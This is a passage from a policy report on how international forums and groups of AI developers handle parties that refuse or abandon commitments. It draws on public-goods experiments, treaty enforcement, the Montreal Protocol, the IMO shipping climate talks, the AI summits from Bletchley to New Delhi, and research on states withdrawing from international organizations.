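| 2 | 15.0 | 3% | 25.0 | 38% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 23% | 38.3 | 37% |
| 4 | 31.5 | 69% | 51.5 | 91% |

Groups with the lower return formed an organization in 95 of 220 rounds, and 79 of these organizations included all four players. Groups with the higher return formed 132 organizations, and 90 of these included all four. On average, volunteers thought it more than 60% likely that all four players would volunteer, so they weren't aiming for a smaller organization and getting a larger one by accident.

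Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unfairness. With the lower return, a member of a three-player organization earned about 3 points more than if nobody had contributed, but an outsider who gave nothing earned about 21 points more than the member. A player who minded this gap even moderately would vote no. This differs somewhat from the conditional cooperation in the earlier experiments, because the players rejected a binding agreement that left somebody out.

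This explanation calls for caution because a single no vote was enough to stop an organization. With the lower return, three volunteers went ahead in only 23% of cases, but that would happen even if each independently voted yes 61% of the time. So most individual players may have been willing to carry on without the fourth.

The rejections may also have been a bargaining tactic. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, and a volunteer who gave up 3 points in one round could gain 8 in every later round if the rejection persuaded the fourth player to join. Full organizations became more common over time, while smaller ones did not.

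Players who rejected an organization often contributed anyway. With the lower return, they gave an average of 4.2 points each in rounds without an organization, which would leave the average player with about 22.5 points, less than a point below what members of a three-player organization would earn. With the higher return, they gave 8.5 points, which would leave the average player with about 33.6, so rejecting a two-player organization may even have been profitable. The best evidence that players cared about fairness comes from groups with the higher return and three volunteers. These volunteers formed the organization only 37% of the time, although each stood to gain about 5 points by doing so.

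The experiment also tested whether players would start an organization, not whether they would continue one after a member had left. Nobody could leave during a round, and every round began with a new vote. Members of an existing forum have already set up their procedures and may not see carrying on as a new decision.

Some governments seem to have reasoned as the students did. Kosfeld and colleagues quote Australia's environment minister, who said in 2001 that he didn't think the Kyoto Protocol would succeed without the United States. In 2006 a scientific council advised the Dutch government not to stick too tightly to the protocol's criteria, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified it. The minister and the council may have believed that the remaining countries were too few to make a difference, so neither case is clear evidence of resentment.

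Having the option to form an organization helped overall. With the lower return, groups that had the option gave 10.6 points on average, and groups that never had it gave 5.0. With the higher return, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when groups with the higher return failed to form an organization, they gave 8.5 points, less than the groups that never had the option. The evidence for this effect is weak, but it suggests that a failed attempt to bind everyone could leave a forum worse off than no attempt.

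### Evidence from other experiments

Burger and Kolstad also found that people contribute more when they can form coalitions. In their experiment, coalitions were larger when contributions brought greater benefits, the reverse of what the stable-coalition model predicts. A coalition formed around a very valuable safety practice might therefore keep more members than the calculation of the smallest profitable group implies. Making the benefits uncertain reduced contributions but had little effect on coalition size.

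Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010) reports less encouraging results. Few players joined when members had to do whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, and asking less of members did not attract more players. Membership and contributions both rose when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound all members. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to accept an agreement depends on how its terms are decided.

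McEvoy and colleagues had coalition members pay for an inspector who could catch and fine members that broke their promise. Paying for inspection raises the number of members a coalition needs. If inspection cost each of the six developers 3 units, four adopters would lose 1 unit each, and the practice would need five adopters. In theory, this should produce larger coalitions and more contributions. In the experiment, it reduced contributions because groups reached the higher number less often and many members cheated even though it was against their financial interest.

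Contributions rose considerably when the experimenters required everyone to join before a coalition could form. Members cheated about as often as before, but coalitions formed more often. Together with the Amsterdam results, this suggests that people are more willing to bind themselves when nobody can stay outside and benefit. However, the players in both experiments were identical, so nobody had an unusually strong reason to refuse. In a real forum, the party that refuses may be the one the commitment would burden most, and requiring everyone to join would then let that party stop the rest.

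## The view that refusal should carry a cost

Instead of requiring everyone to join, an agreement can let parties stay out but penalize them for it. In the example of the six developers, one that left the full group was 7 units better off. If the others could impose a penalty of 8 units, it would stay, and they wouldn't have to threaten to abandon the practice themselves.

### Why deeper commitments need enforcement

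One objection is that states mostly keep their treaties without such a threat. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars argued that when a state fails to comply, the usual reasons are an ambiguous text, a lack of money or staff, or a change in circumstances. Advice and assistance deal with these problems better than sanctions, which are costly, work mainly against weak states and may lead to repeated retaliation.

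Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states choose which treaties to sign. They argue that states may comply without enforcement because most of their treaties require only small changes, and compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

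Deeper treaties are more valuable, but also more tempting to break. If the six developers' practice cost twice as much and brought twice the benefit, each would gain 16 units from full adoption instead of 8. But a developer would also gain 14 units by leaving, up from 7, so a penalty of 8 would no longer deter it. In the paper's illustration, two states with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each punishes cheating by suspending the deal. A suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a permanent end to the deal can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

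The historical evidence is suggestive. The SALT II arms treaty, which had no strong enforcement, let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. World trade rules became deeper as their enforcement grew stronger. Under the old system, a state that lost a dispute could veto retaliation, whereas the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorizes it unless every member objects. However, governments that want deep cooperation may also be more willing to accept enforcement, so one need not have caused the other. Downs and colleagues also acknowledge that some deep arms treaties had no enforcement provisions, such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. They suspect the political collapse of the Soviet Union makes these treaties look deeper than they were.

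The argument for penalizing members that cheat also applies to parties that decline the commitments, because a penalty for cheating won't deter a party that can leave without consequence.

### A club with a tariff

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members would each keep a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on the carbon emitted in making the goods, because a tax on that carbon would miss most emissions. For instance, coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

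Club members can use a tariff to penalize only the party that refuses, because trade is separate from the commitment itself. Players who can punish a free rider only by contributing less also hurt the other contributors.

Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose if all other high-income countries had joined a club with a $25 carbon price. The figures are in billions of dollars per year.

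| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain as a member by taxing imports from non-members. Without that gain, it would still be $7.4 billion better off joining than staying out, losing $1.2 billion instead of $8.6 billion.

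Nordhaus then simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%, and let 15 countries and regions decide whether to join. With no tariff, nobody joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, most or all joined even when the tariff was low. At $50, a 5% tariff was almost enough to bring the world's average carbon price up to the target. At $100, some stayed out even when the tariff was 10%, because cutting emissions cost them more than the tariff did. A small club also taxes less of an outsider's trade, which weakens the penalty. With medium tariffs, aiming for $100 therefore produced a lower average price than aiming for $50.

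These results depend on two assumptions about trade: that a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, and that outsiders don't retaliate. They are so favorable that the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a club with a 2% tariff even if it were the only member. Governments often do retaliate, and Nordhaus wants trade law amended to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) instead proposes a club meant to fit existing trade law. It would allow lower tariffs and a later deadline for developing countries with low emissions, but not for the largest emitters.

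The model also assumes that governments pursue their national economic interest. A government that objects to the commitment on principle may accept the tariff and stay out.

### Penalties from mild to severe

The mildest penalty is publicity. Any member can easily name a refuser, so the threat is credible, but publicity works only if the refuser's customers, voters or staff disapprove. Some refusers publicize their position themselves. In November 2026 the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, told an industry convention that a proposed climate rule for shipping "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced", as reported in Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026).

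A forum can also take away a party's vote, its seat at meetings or its access to information. International organizations did this and more to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Buscemi's *Outcasting the Aggressor* ranks their measures by severity. The Danube Commission, which deals with navigation on the river, excluded Russia's representatives by nine votes to one. These organizations were punishing a war, but a forum could use the same measures against a party that refuses a commitment. The threat is credible if the other members have the votes to carry it out. But they lose any information the excluded party would have shared, and they can't use this penalty on a party that never joined.

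Inspectors can also look more closely at parties that decline to join an agreement. The European Commission, for example, has warned AI developers that don't sign its code of practice that they may receive more requests for information. Such a warning is credible when the inspector already has legal authority over the refuser. The inspector has to pay for extra staff, and the refuser loses time and faces delays. But inspection deters little if nobody acts on the findings. Downs and colleagues cite a history of the 1920s naval arms treaty, according to which the United States missed most of Japan's violations and domestic politics limited its response to the ones it knew about.

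Excluding the refuser from benefits is a more severe penalty. In 2022 the World Bank stopped new lending to Russia, and the International Labour Organization stopped most of its technical assistance. The threat of exclusion is strongest when the refuser can't get the benefit elsewhere and the members lose little by withholding it. Some of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the refusal, such as those a canceled project would have helped.

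Trade measures can do much more damage, but they usually hurt both sides. Nordhaus's example is European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. A threat to restrict trade is more credible when the members' companies would profit from losing a foreign competitor, although their customers may pay higher prices.

A forum's last resort is to suspend or expel a member. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. People in Russia could then no longer take complaints about new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights. Expulsion also reduces the forum's leverage, because it can no longer threaten to take membership away.

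Buscemi found that several organizations penalized Russia without a specific rule allowing it. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, suspended Russia although the council's treaty provides for suspension only when a member fails to pay. If members of a forum want to be able to threaten suspension, they would do better to write it into the rules at the start, before they know whom it will affect.

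### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known success of this approach is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties had to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting them to those countries in 1993. Restrictions on products containing the chemicals followed. A country outside the treaty could avoid these trade restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

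The threat was credible from the start. The protocol could take effect only once countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so an outsider stood to lose most of its market and many of its suppliers. The ban also cost the parties little, because their own producers gained from the loss of foreign competitors.

Scholars dispute how much the restrictions mattered. The economist Scott Barrett gave them much of the credit in his later work, and Nordhaus cites his review of treaties on global public goods, which found that the few that substantially changed behavior included penalties of this kind. In 1994, however, Barrett wrote that the protocol might not have brought much more benefit than countries acting separately. Downs and colleagues quote this and a similar conclusion by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, that the treaty codified cuts polluters were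 already prepared to make. They add that most of the cuts came before ratification. Substitutes were becoming available, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs explain why rich countries cut their use better than they explain why almost every other country joined the Montreal Protocol, since a government can switch to a substitute without signing a treaty. The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties gave governments one reason to sign, and financial help gave them another. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch.

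The skeptics were also writing while the treaty was still developing. The original text required countries to cut CFCs by only about half, and later amendments required them to phase CFCs out. The restrictions may have mattered more as the commitment deepened, as Downs and colleagues would predict. This is hard to test because the restrictions applied to all outsiders at once and the parties rarely used them, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it wasn't needed.

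### The same standard at the port

Members can sometimes apply their standard to outsiders without persuading them to join. A ship is normally subject to the law of its flag state, the country where it is registered. If that country rejects a safety convention, the ship's owner might avoid the cost of complying. To prevent this, several maritime conventions require members to treat ships from non-member states no more favorably than their own. Inspectors in a member's port can therefore board such a ship, check it against the convention and detain it if it is unsafe.

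The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 has such a clause. It sets standards for seafarers' working conditions, including hours of rest and protection from accidents. The United States didn't ratify it, but its Coast Guard set up a voluntary program to certify that American ships meet the standards, so that foreign ports would be less likely to delay them. American shipowners therefore had a reason to comply even though their government had declined to ratify.

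Port inspection is credible because the ship is already in the harbor, where the port state has authority over it. The owner bears most of the cost, through repairs and lost sailing time. But inspection doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous ship that never calls at a member's port, and it works only where the ports are valuable enough that owners won't avoid them.

### When the refuser is stronger than the forum

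Parties that refuse a commitment can impose penalties too. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft climate measure called the Net-Zero Framework, which then needed only formal adoption. Ships would have had to meet limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of their fuel or pay into a fund for cleaner shipping if they exceeded them.

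Before the adoption meeting that October, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries backing the charge, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Governments then approved a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year, by 57 votes to 49 according to Schuler's *FMC Chair Joins U.S. Opposition to IMO Carbon Plan With Warning* (2026).

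The framework regained some support in the spring of 2026. Researchers at University College London counted 59 countries in favor of using it as the basis for further work and 51 that wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *UCL Sees Pendulum Swinging Back to NZF Favour*. Five countries had switched back to supporting it and ten had moved from abstention to support, while only two had moved the other way. But no binding decision was due at that spring's meeting, so supporting the framework carried less risk. Adoption also requires two-thirds of the parties voting, and the 59 supporters were about 54% of the 110 countries counted.

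The US threats became more specific that year. DiBella joined the American delegation in April and cited her commission's powers to fine foreign ships and, in some cases, bar them from American ports. MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that she warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal.

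The IMO's environment committee met again at the end of November and decided on the first day not to hold the adoption session planned for that Friday, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*. The talks ended on 4 December with a three-page outline and no legal text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Negotiations on a new text resume in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

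The outline moves closer to the opponents' position. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the framework's two levels of emissions targets with a single one, at least at first, which was one of the United States' conditions. Shipowners that miss the target could also invest in emissions-cutting projects and keep the returns, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The opponents haven't won everything, because a mandatory charge is still under negotiation.

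The threats contributed to the delay, but so did oil producers' own objections to the framework and some other governments' preference for a different design. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. He argued that forcing one could have left the organization without the unity it would need later to write guidelines and set up verification, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

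Still, the United States had the stronger position. It controls ports that shipowners and flag states can hardly do without, while the IMO has little that the United States wants enough to change its mind. Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders don't retaliate does not hold here, because the United States threatened to punish the parties that wanted to go ahead.

Supporters still have some leverage. The European Union and Britain already have similar rules, and the EU's apply to ships of any flag that call at its ports. But their own companies bear part of the cost of acting alone. The German shipowners' association, which had backed a global rule, has warned that the difference in standards distorts competition.

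### What AI developers might want

Penalizing a refuser works only if the group controls something the refuser wants and can't easily get elsewhere. For AI developers, this could include government contracts, computing power, insurance and information about threats.

Governments could buy AI systems only from developers that keep a commitment. Those governments would lose access to a refuser's product, which might be the best available. The threat of lost sales would also be weak if the refuser's largest government customer agreed with the refusal.

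Computing power may offer more leverage, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. The United States already restricts their export on national security grounds, under rules that depend largely on the buyer's country. Chipmakers would lose sales if supply depended on a developer's safety practices, and a developer that designs its own chips would be harder to pressure. Insurers could charge more or refuse cover to developers that skip agreed tests, but a rich company can bear many losses itself.

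No shared safety commitment clearly decides who gets contracts, chips or insurance now, although individual contracts and policies may contain undisclosed safety conditions. Access to threat information comes closer to depending on such a commitment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, expects its members to show a commitment to safety. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities and threats.

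That doesn't give signatories of the Paris Call leverage over the two large developers that stayed out, since Google helped to found the Forum and Meta joined it in 2024. Withholding warnings is also a poor way to punish a company whose models could harm the public. If a developer doesn't learn that attackers have found a way around its safeguards, the attackers' victims suffer much of the harm.

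## The view that a forum should loosen its terms to keep members in

The IMO's secretary-general defended the delay to the shipping rules partly by arguing that members would need their unity later. A more general version of this view is that a forum should weaken its terms if it would otherwise lose an important party.

Much of the case comes from the managerial school, whose scholars trace most non-compliance to causes such as unclear rules and prefer assistance to sanctions. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that states usually mean to keep their treaties, because they helped to write them and because officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to weigh each decision anew. Domestic politics can still prevent compliance, for example when a government promises a law and its parliament rejects it.

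The Chayeses also thought that a treaty can survive some violations. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere also forbade underground tests that spread radioactive debris across a border. Some American and Soviet tests spread debris across borders anyway, and the two governments complained to each other but kept the treaty.

This theory concerns states that have already signed. Applying it to a state that refuses to sign assumes that better drafting, practical help or patience can overcome the state's objection. Britain's objection in February 2025 was partly of this kind, since Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity. A government that opposes the aim of a commitment is harder to persuade, but it may change its mind or lose an election. While a reluctant state remains a member, its officials hear the other members' evidence, and a new government can agree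 to more without having to join first.

### Ways to loosen a commitment

Some tools, such as reservations, loosen a commitment only for the party that objects. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or it would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols both forbid reservations.

An opt-out lets an existing member escape a new rule. Members of the International Whaling Commission can exempt themselves from a decision by objecting in time. Norway did so after the commission voted in 1982 to ban commercial whaling, and it has remained a member while continuing to hunt whales. Iceland didn't object, left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban. Flexible terms kept Norway in and helped bring Iceland back, but neither country accepted the ban.

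Staged duties give some members more time. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let developing countries delay their cuts for ten years. With self-chosen targets, each member decides how much to do. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change obliges every country to submit a target but not to meet it.

Softer wording usually loosens a commitment for everyone. Shortly before governments adopted the Paris Agreement, American negotiators objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions targets. The final text uses "should", which made it easier for President Obama to join without the Senate's consent, but the United States has since left the agreement twice.

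### Breadth against depth

If every member has to follow the same rule, a forum can demand no more than its least willing member will accept. Suppose six developers differ in how many safety tests they would agree to run on each new model. The most willing would accept 12, the next 10, and so on down to 2. The table shows what happens as the group admits less willing members, assuming outsiders run no tests.

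| Members | Tests each member runs | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |

Including all six developers halves the number of tests compared with a group of three or four. Downs and colleagues argued that a forum can avoid some of this loss by starting with its most willing members and admitting others later.

Michael Gilligan replies in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off depends on assuming that all members adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, admitting a reluctant party need not weaken what the others do. In the example, each of the six developers could promise the most tests it would accept, and together they would run 42.

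This works only if the first developer will still run 12 tests when the sixth runs two. It might not if it is a conditional cooperator or if it loses customers to less careful rivals. The table also assumes that safety depends on the total number of tests. If safety depends instead on the least careful developer, the group of six is the best in the table, because the sixth developer runs two tests instead of none. Different duties would then add nothing, because the least careful developer would still run only two.

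Gilligan's argument implies that reservations, opt-outs and self-chosen targets are better than softer wording, because they let willing members keep their stronger promises. The governmental AI summits mostly used softer wording.

### Four summits compared

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each ended with a non-binding text. The table compares them. Its country counts exclude international organizations such as the European Union.

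| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul (ministers), 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| US, UK and China | All three | US and UK | China | All three |
| Gravest AI risks named | "Catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | Harm to the integrity of information | None |
| Developers' part | A strong responsibility for safety, including testing | Help governments to decide when a risk is severe | Earlier voluntary commitments | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
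| Shared research | Frontier AI safety | Test data and guidelines from safety institutes | Effects on energy and jobs | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country.

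The Seoul ministers were more specific. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), says they planned to work with companies and others on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not sign this one.

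The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no such proposals. Its signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. Most of the statement is about access to AI, sustainability, work and international governance.

The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It contains "voluntary" ten times, a word that does not appear in the 2023 Bletchley text. At Bletchley, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks from the most capable models, but in 2026 they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

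None of these texts is deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because none requires governments to do much that they would not have done anyway. That may be why the United States and China could both endorse a warning of catastrophe in 2023. The New Delhi summit therefore removed few duties. The more important loss was a shared description of the dangers, which governments could have cited when asking each other to do more.

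The New Delhi text gained endorsements as it came out. On the Friday the organizers had expected to publish it, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 signatories had joined, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The next day, Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported 86 countries. The ministry's list has 90 countries, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Russia and Iran as well as the United States, Britain and China. It also includes 51 of the 58 countries that signed in Paris. South Africa and Nigeria are among the seven that are missing, though their absence doesn't show that they objected to the text.

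### Why the wording became softer

The delay in publishing the text is one piece of evidence that India may have softened it to win back the United States and Britain. Vaishnaw explained the delay by saying, "We are just trying to maximize the number", but a host can seek more signatures without changing the text. On the Friday, MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) quoted closing words from a draft that the EU was considering, and they match the final version.

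The wording is better evidence. The Paris statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and its signatories wanted more coordination of international governance. Katz (2025), in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*, reported that Vice President JD Vance had criticized Europe's regulation of technology companies before the statement's release. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "governance". It instead includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. Whether or not India made these changes for Washington's benefit, they removed likely obstacles to an American signature.

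Much of the safety language had disappeared before anyone refused to sign, so the refusals do not explain its removal. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025, almost two weeks before the United States and Britain declined to sign. The draft barely mentioned AI risks. American officials already seemed unlikely to sign, so France could in theory have weakened the text to win them over, but then keeping "inclusive and sustainable" in the title would have been odd. Britain's complaint that the statement did not adequately address national security also suggests that softer safety language was a poor way to win over both countries.

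The hosts had their own reasons to change the summits' focus. Bhatt (2026), in *From Safety to Impact*, describes how Paris broadened the agenda to include sustainability and access to infrastructure, and how New Delhi moved it toward adoption and development. India was the first host from the Global South. A month before the New Delhi summit, Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, described India's approach as focused on inclusion and recommended voluntary mechanisms. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the shift partly to a widespread fear of being excluded from AI's benefits.

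Better relations may have mattered too. During the summit, the United States and India signed a separate declaration on AI that favored an approach friendly to entrepreneurs. Without a public record of the drafting, it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. The hosts' priorities probably explain most of the loss of safety language, while American objections more plausibly explain the missing references to governance.

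### Effects on other forums

The international network of AI safety institutes is a natural place to check whether refusal or softening in one forum spreads to others. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models or support research on how to test them. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in November 2024 to advance cooperation on AI safety, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

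In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change came ten months after the Paris refusals, but the refusals may not have caused it. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names. A shift in the two governments' priorities could explain the refusals and all three name changes.

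The network seems to have continued most of its technical work under the new name. It later met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Brookings described the American institute as still active in the network in March 2026. People who favor looser terms hope for this kind of result, although the network might have kept the Americans under its old name too.

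By contrast, endorsements fell at the latest summit on military AI. On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The total had reached 40 by the end of the month, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The first two summits drew more than 50 endorsements in 2023 and more than 60 in 2024.

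RSIS counts China among the endorsers in 2023 but not in 2024, while Dawn reported that China endorsed neither text. If RSIS is right, endorsements rose after the first refusal by a major power, which counts against the idea that one refusal drives others away. They fell only when the United States declined as well, but several other things had changed by then. Delegates said tensions between the United States and Europe made some governments hesitate to sign joint texts. RSIS blames the summit's delay for a loss of momentum, and a UN researcher who advised on the process told Reuters that some governments disliked endorsing more concrete policies.

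About two weeks after A Coruña, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text, so neither was refusing international statements on AI in general. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. The New Delhi text contained no such restrictions. The two results fit the trade-off between how many countries join and how much they commit to, but the difference in subject could also explain them.

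### Whether returning refusers accepted more

Keeping a reluctant party in a weaker agreement is most valuable if that party later accepts a stronger one. The summit series offers three possible examples. China did not endorse the Seoul text but endorsed the next two, while the United States and Britain declined the Paris statement and later endorsed the New Delhi one.

So far, neither China nor the United States has accepted a stronger text from such a gathering. On the Friday before the New Delhi text came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also warned that policies focused on safety and "speculative risks" entrench established companies and isolate developing countries. He welcomed the summits' move away from safety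 but suspected that it was largely cosmetic. Brookings sees the American endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation. It may be, but the United States did not have to retract anything it had said in order to sign.

The Paris Call of November 2026 gave governments a chance to accept more, but neither the United States nor China is on the published lists of signatories. The lists differ on whether Britain signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting and proposed to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Even if Britain did sign, that is weak support for loosening terms, because Britain had wanted more on national security in 2025 and probably didn't need a softer text.

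Six days later, the United States and Britain signed another AI declaration with eight other countries. The American-led agreement is meant to protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). It contains new promises of cooperation but is not a safety commitment of the kind discussed at the earlier summits.

Nine months is a short time to persuade a government, and managerial scholars would expect it to take years. The Montreal Protocol shows that a modest agreement can become much stronger. But its members could also restrict trade and offer money from a fund, so it doesn't show that patience alone is enough.

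### Whether an empty text is worse than a smaller group

Critics of the New Delhi declaration think the forum got its many signatures by agreeing to almost nothing. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as evidence that the AI industry approved of the agenda and that the agenda did little to protect the public. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the declaration has no mechanism for holding anyone to its principles.

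A text like this could do harm if governments cite it as proof that they have dealt with a problem, or if the next round of negotiations starts from its wording. A smaller group could instead keep the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had begun to discuss. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was less critical, calling the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and saying that countries should build on them with binding ones.

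Supporters of broad membership can also point to work that has continued. Switzerland will host another summit in 2027. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he led. This expert review of research on the risks of advanced AI covers model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the declaration leaves out. Work is also under way on a new version of the framework companies use to tell the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, how they manage AI risks.

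However, the report, the reporting framework and the institutes' network all began before the New Delhi summit, and its declaration doesn't mention any of them. They might have continued without the summit. But it gave the people behind them an audience that included governments with little interest in a meeting about safety, and a smaller group would have found those governments harder to reach.

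Governments can agree to a soft text with almost everyone and still seek a firmer one with fewer partners. Five of the six states on Canada's list of Paris Call signatories had endorsed the soft New Delhi text nine months earlier.

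## What happened among states after one refused or left

A forum can lose an important party whether it threatens penalties or softens its terms. States have left treaties and international organizations hundreds of times, so researchers can compare what followed.

### Whether organizations survive

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations*, examined 532 organizations between 1909 and 2014. They counted an organization as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years, or dissolved its secretariat, but not if another organization replaced or absorbed it. By this definition, 136 of the 532 died. Only 7% of these deaths came after a withdrawal, and only 13% of withdrawals preceded a death, sometimes by many years.

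These percentages don't show how a withdrawal changes an organization's risk of death, because organizations that lose members may already have been unusually strong or weak. The researchers therefore used a survival model to estimate how a withdrawal announced in one year changed that risk in the next. The model compares organizations of the same age and adjusts for differences in region, purpose and size.

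The table converts their estimates into hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means the risk doubled, and 1 means it stayed the same. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Withdrawal in the previous year | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By any member | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| By each additional member | 0.264 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| By a founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
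| By an economically powerful member | −36.989 | Almost 0 | Not meaningful |

Neither an average withdrawal nor several at once had a statistically significant effect on an organization's risk of dying. The researchers take this as support for their view that most organizations can withstand the loss of a member. But the estimate for a withdrawal by any member ranges from less than half the usual risk to more than six times as much, so the data are also compatible with a large effect. An earlier draft of the article, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly*, used data going back to 1815 and found that the risk rose with the share of members leaving. The published version does not, so the answer may depend on which years and organizations the researchers include.

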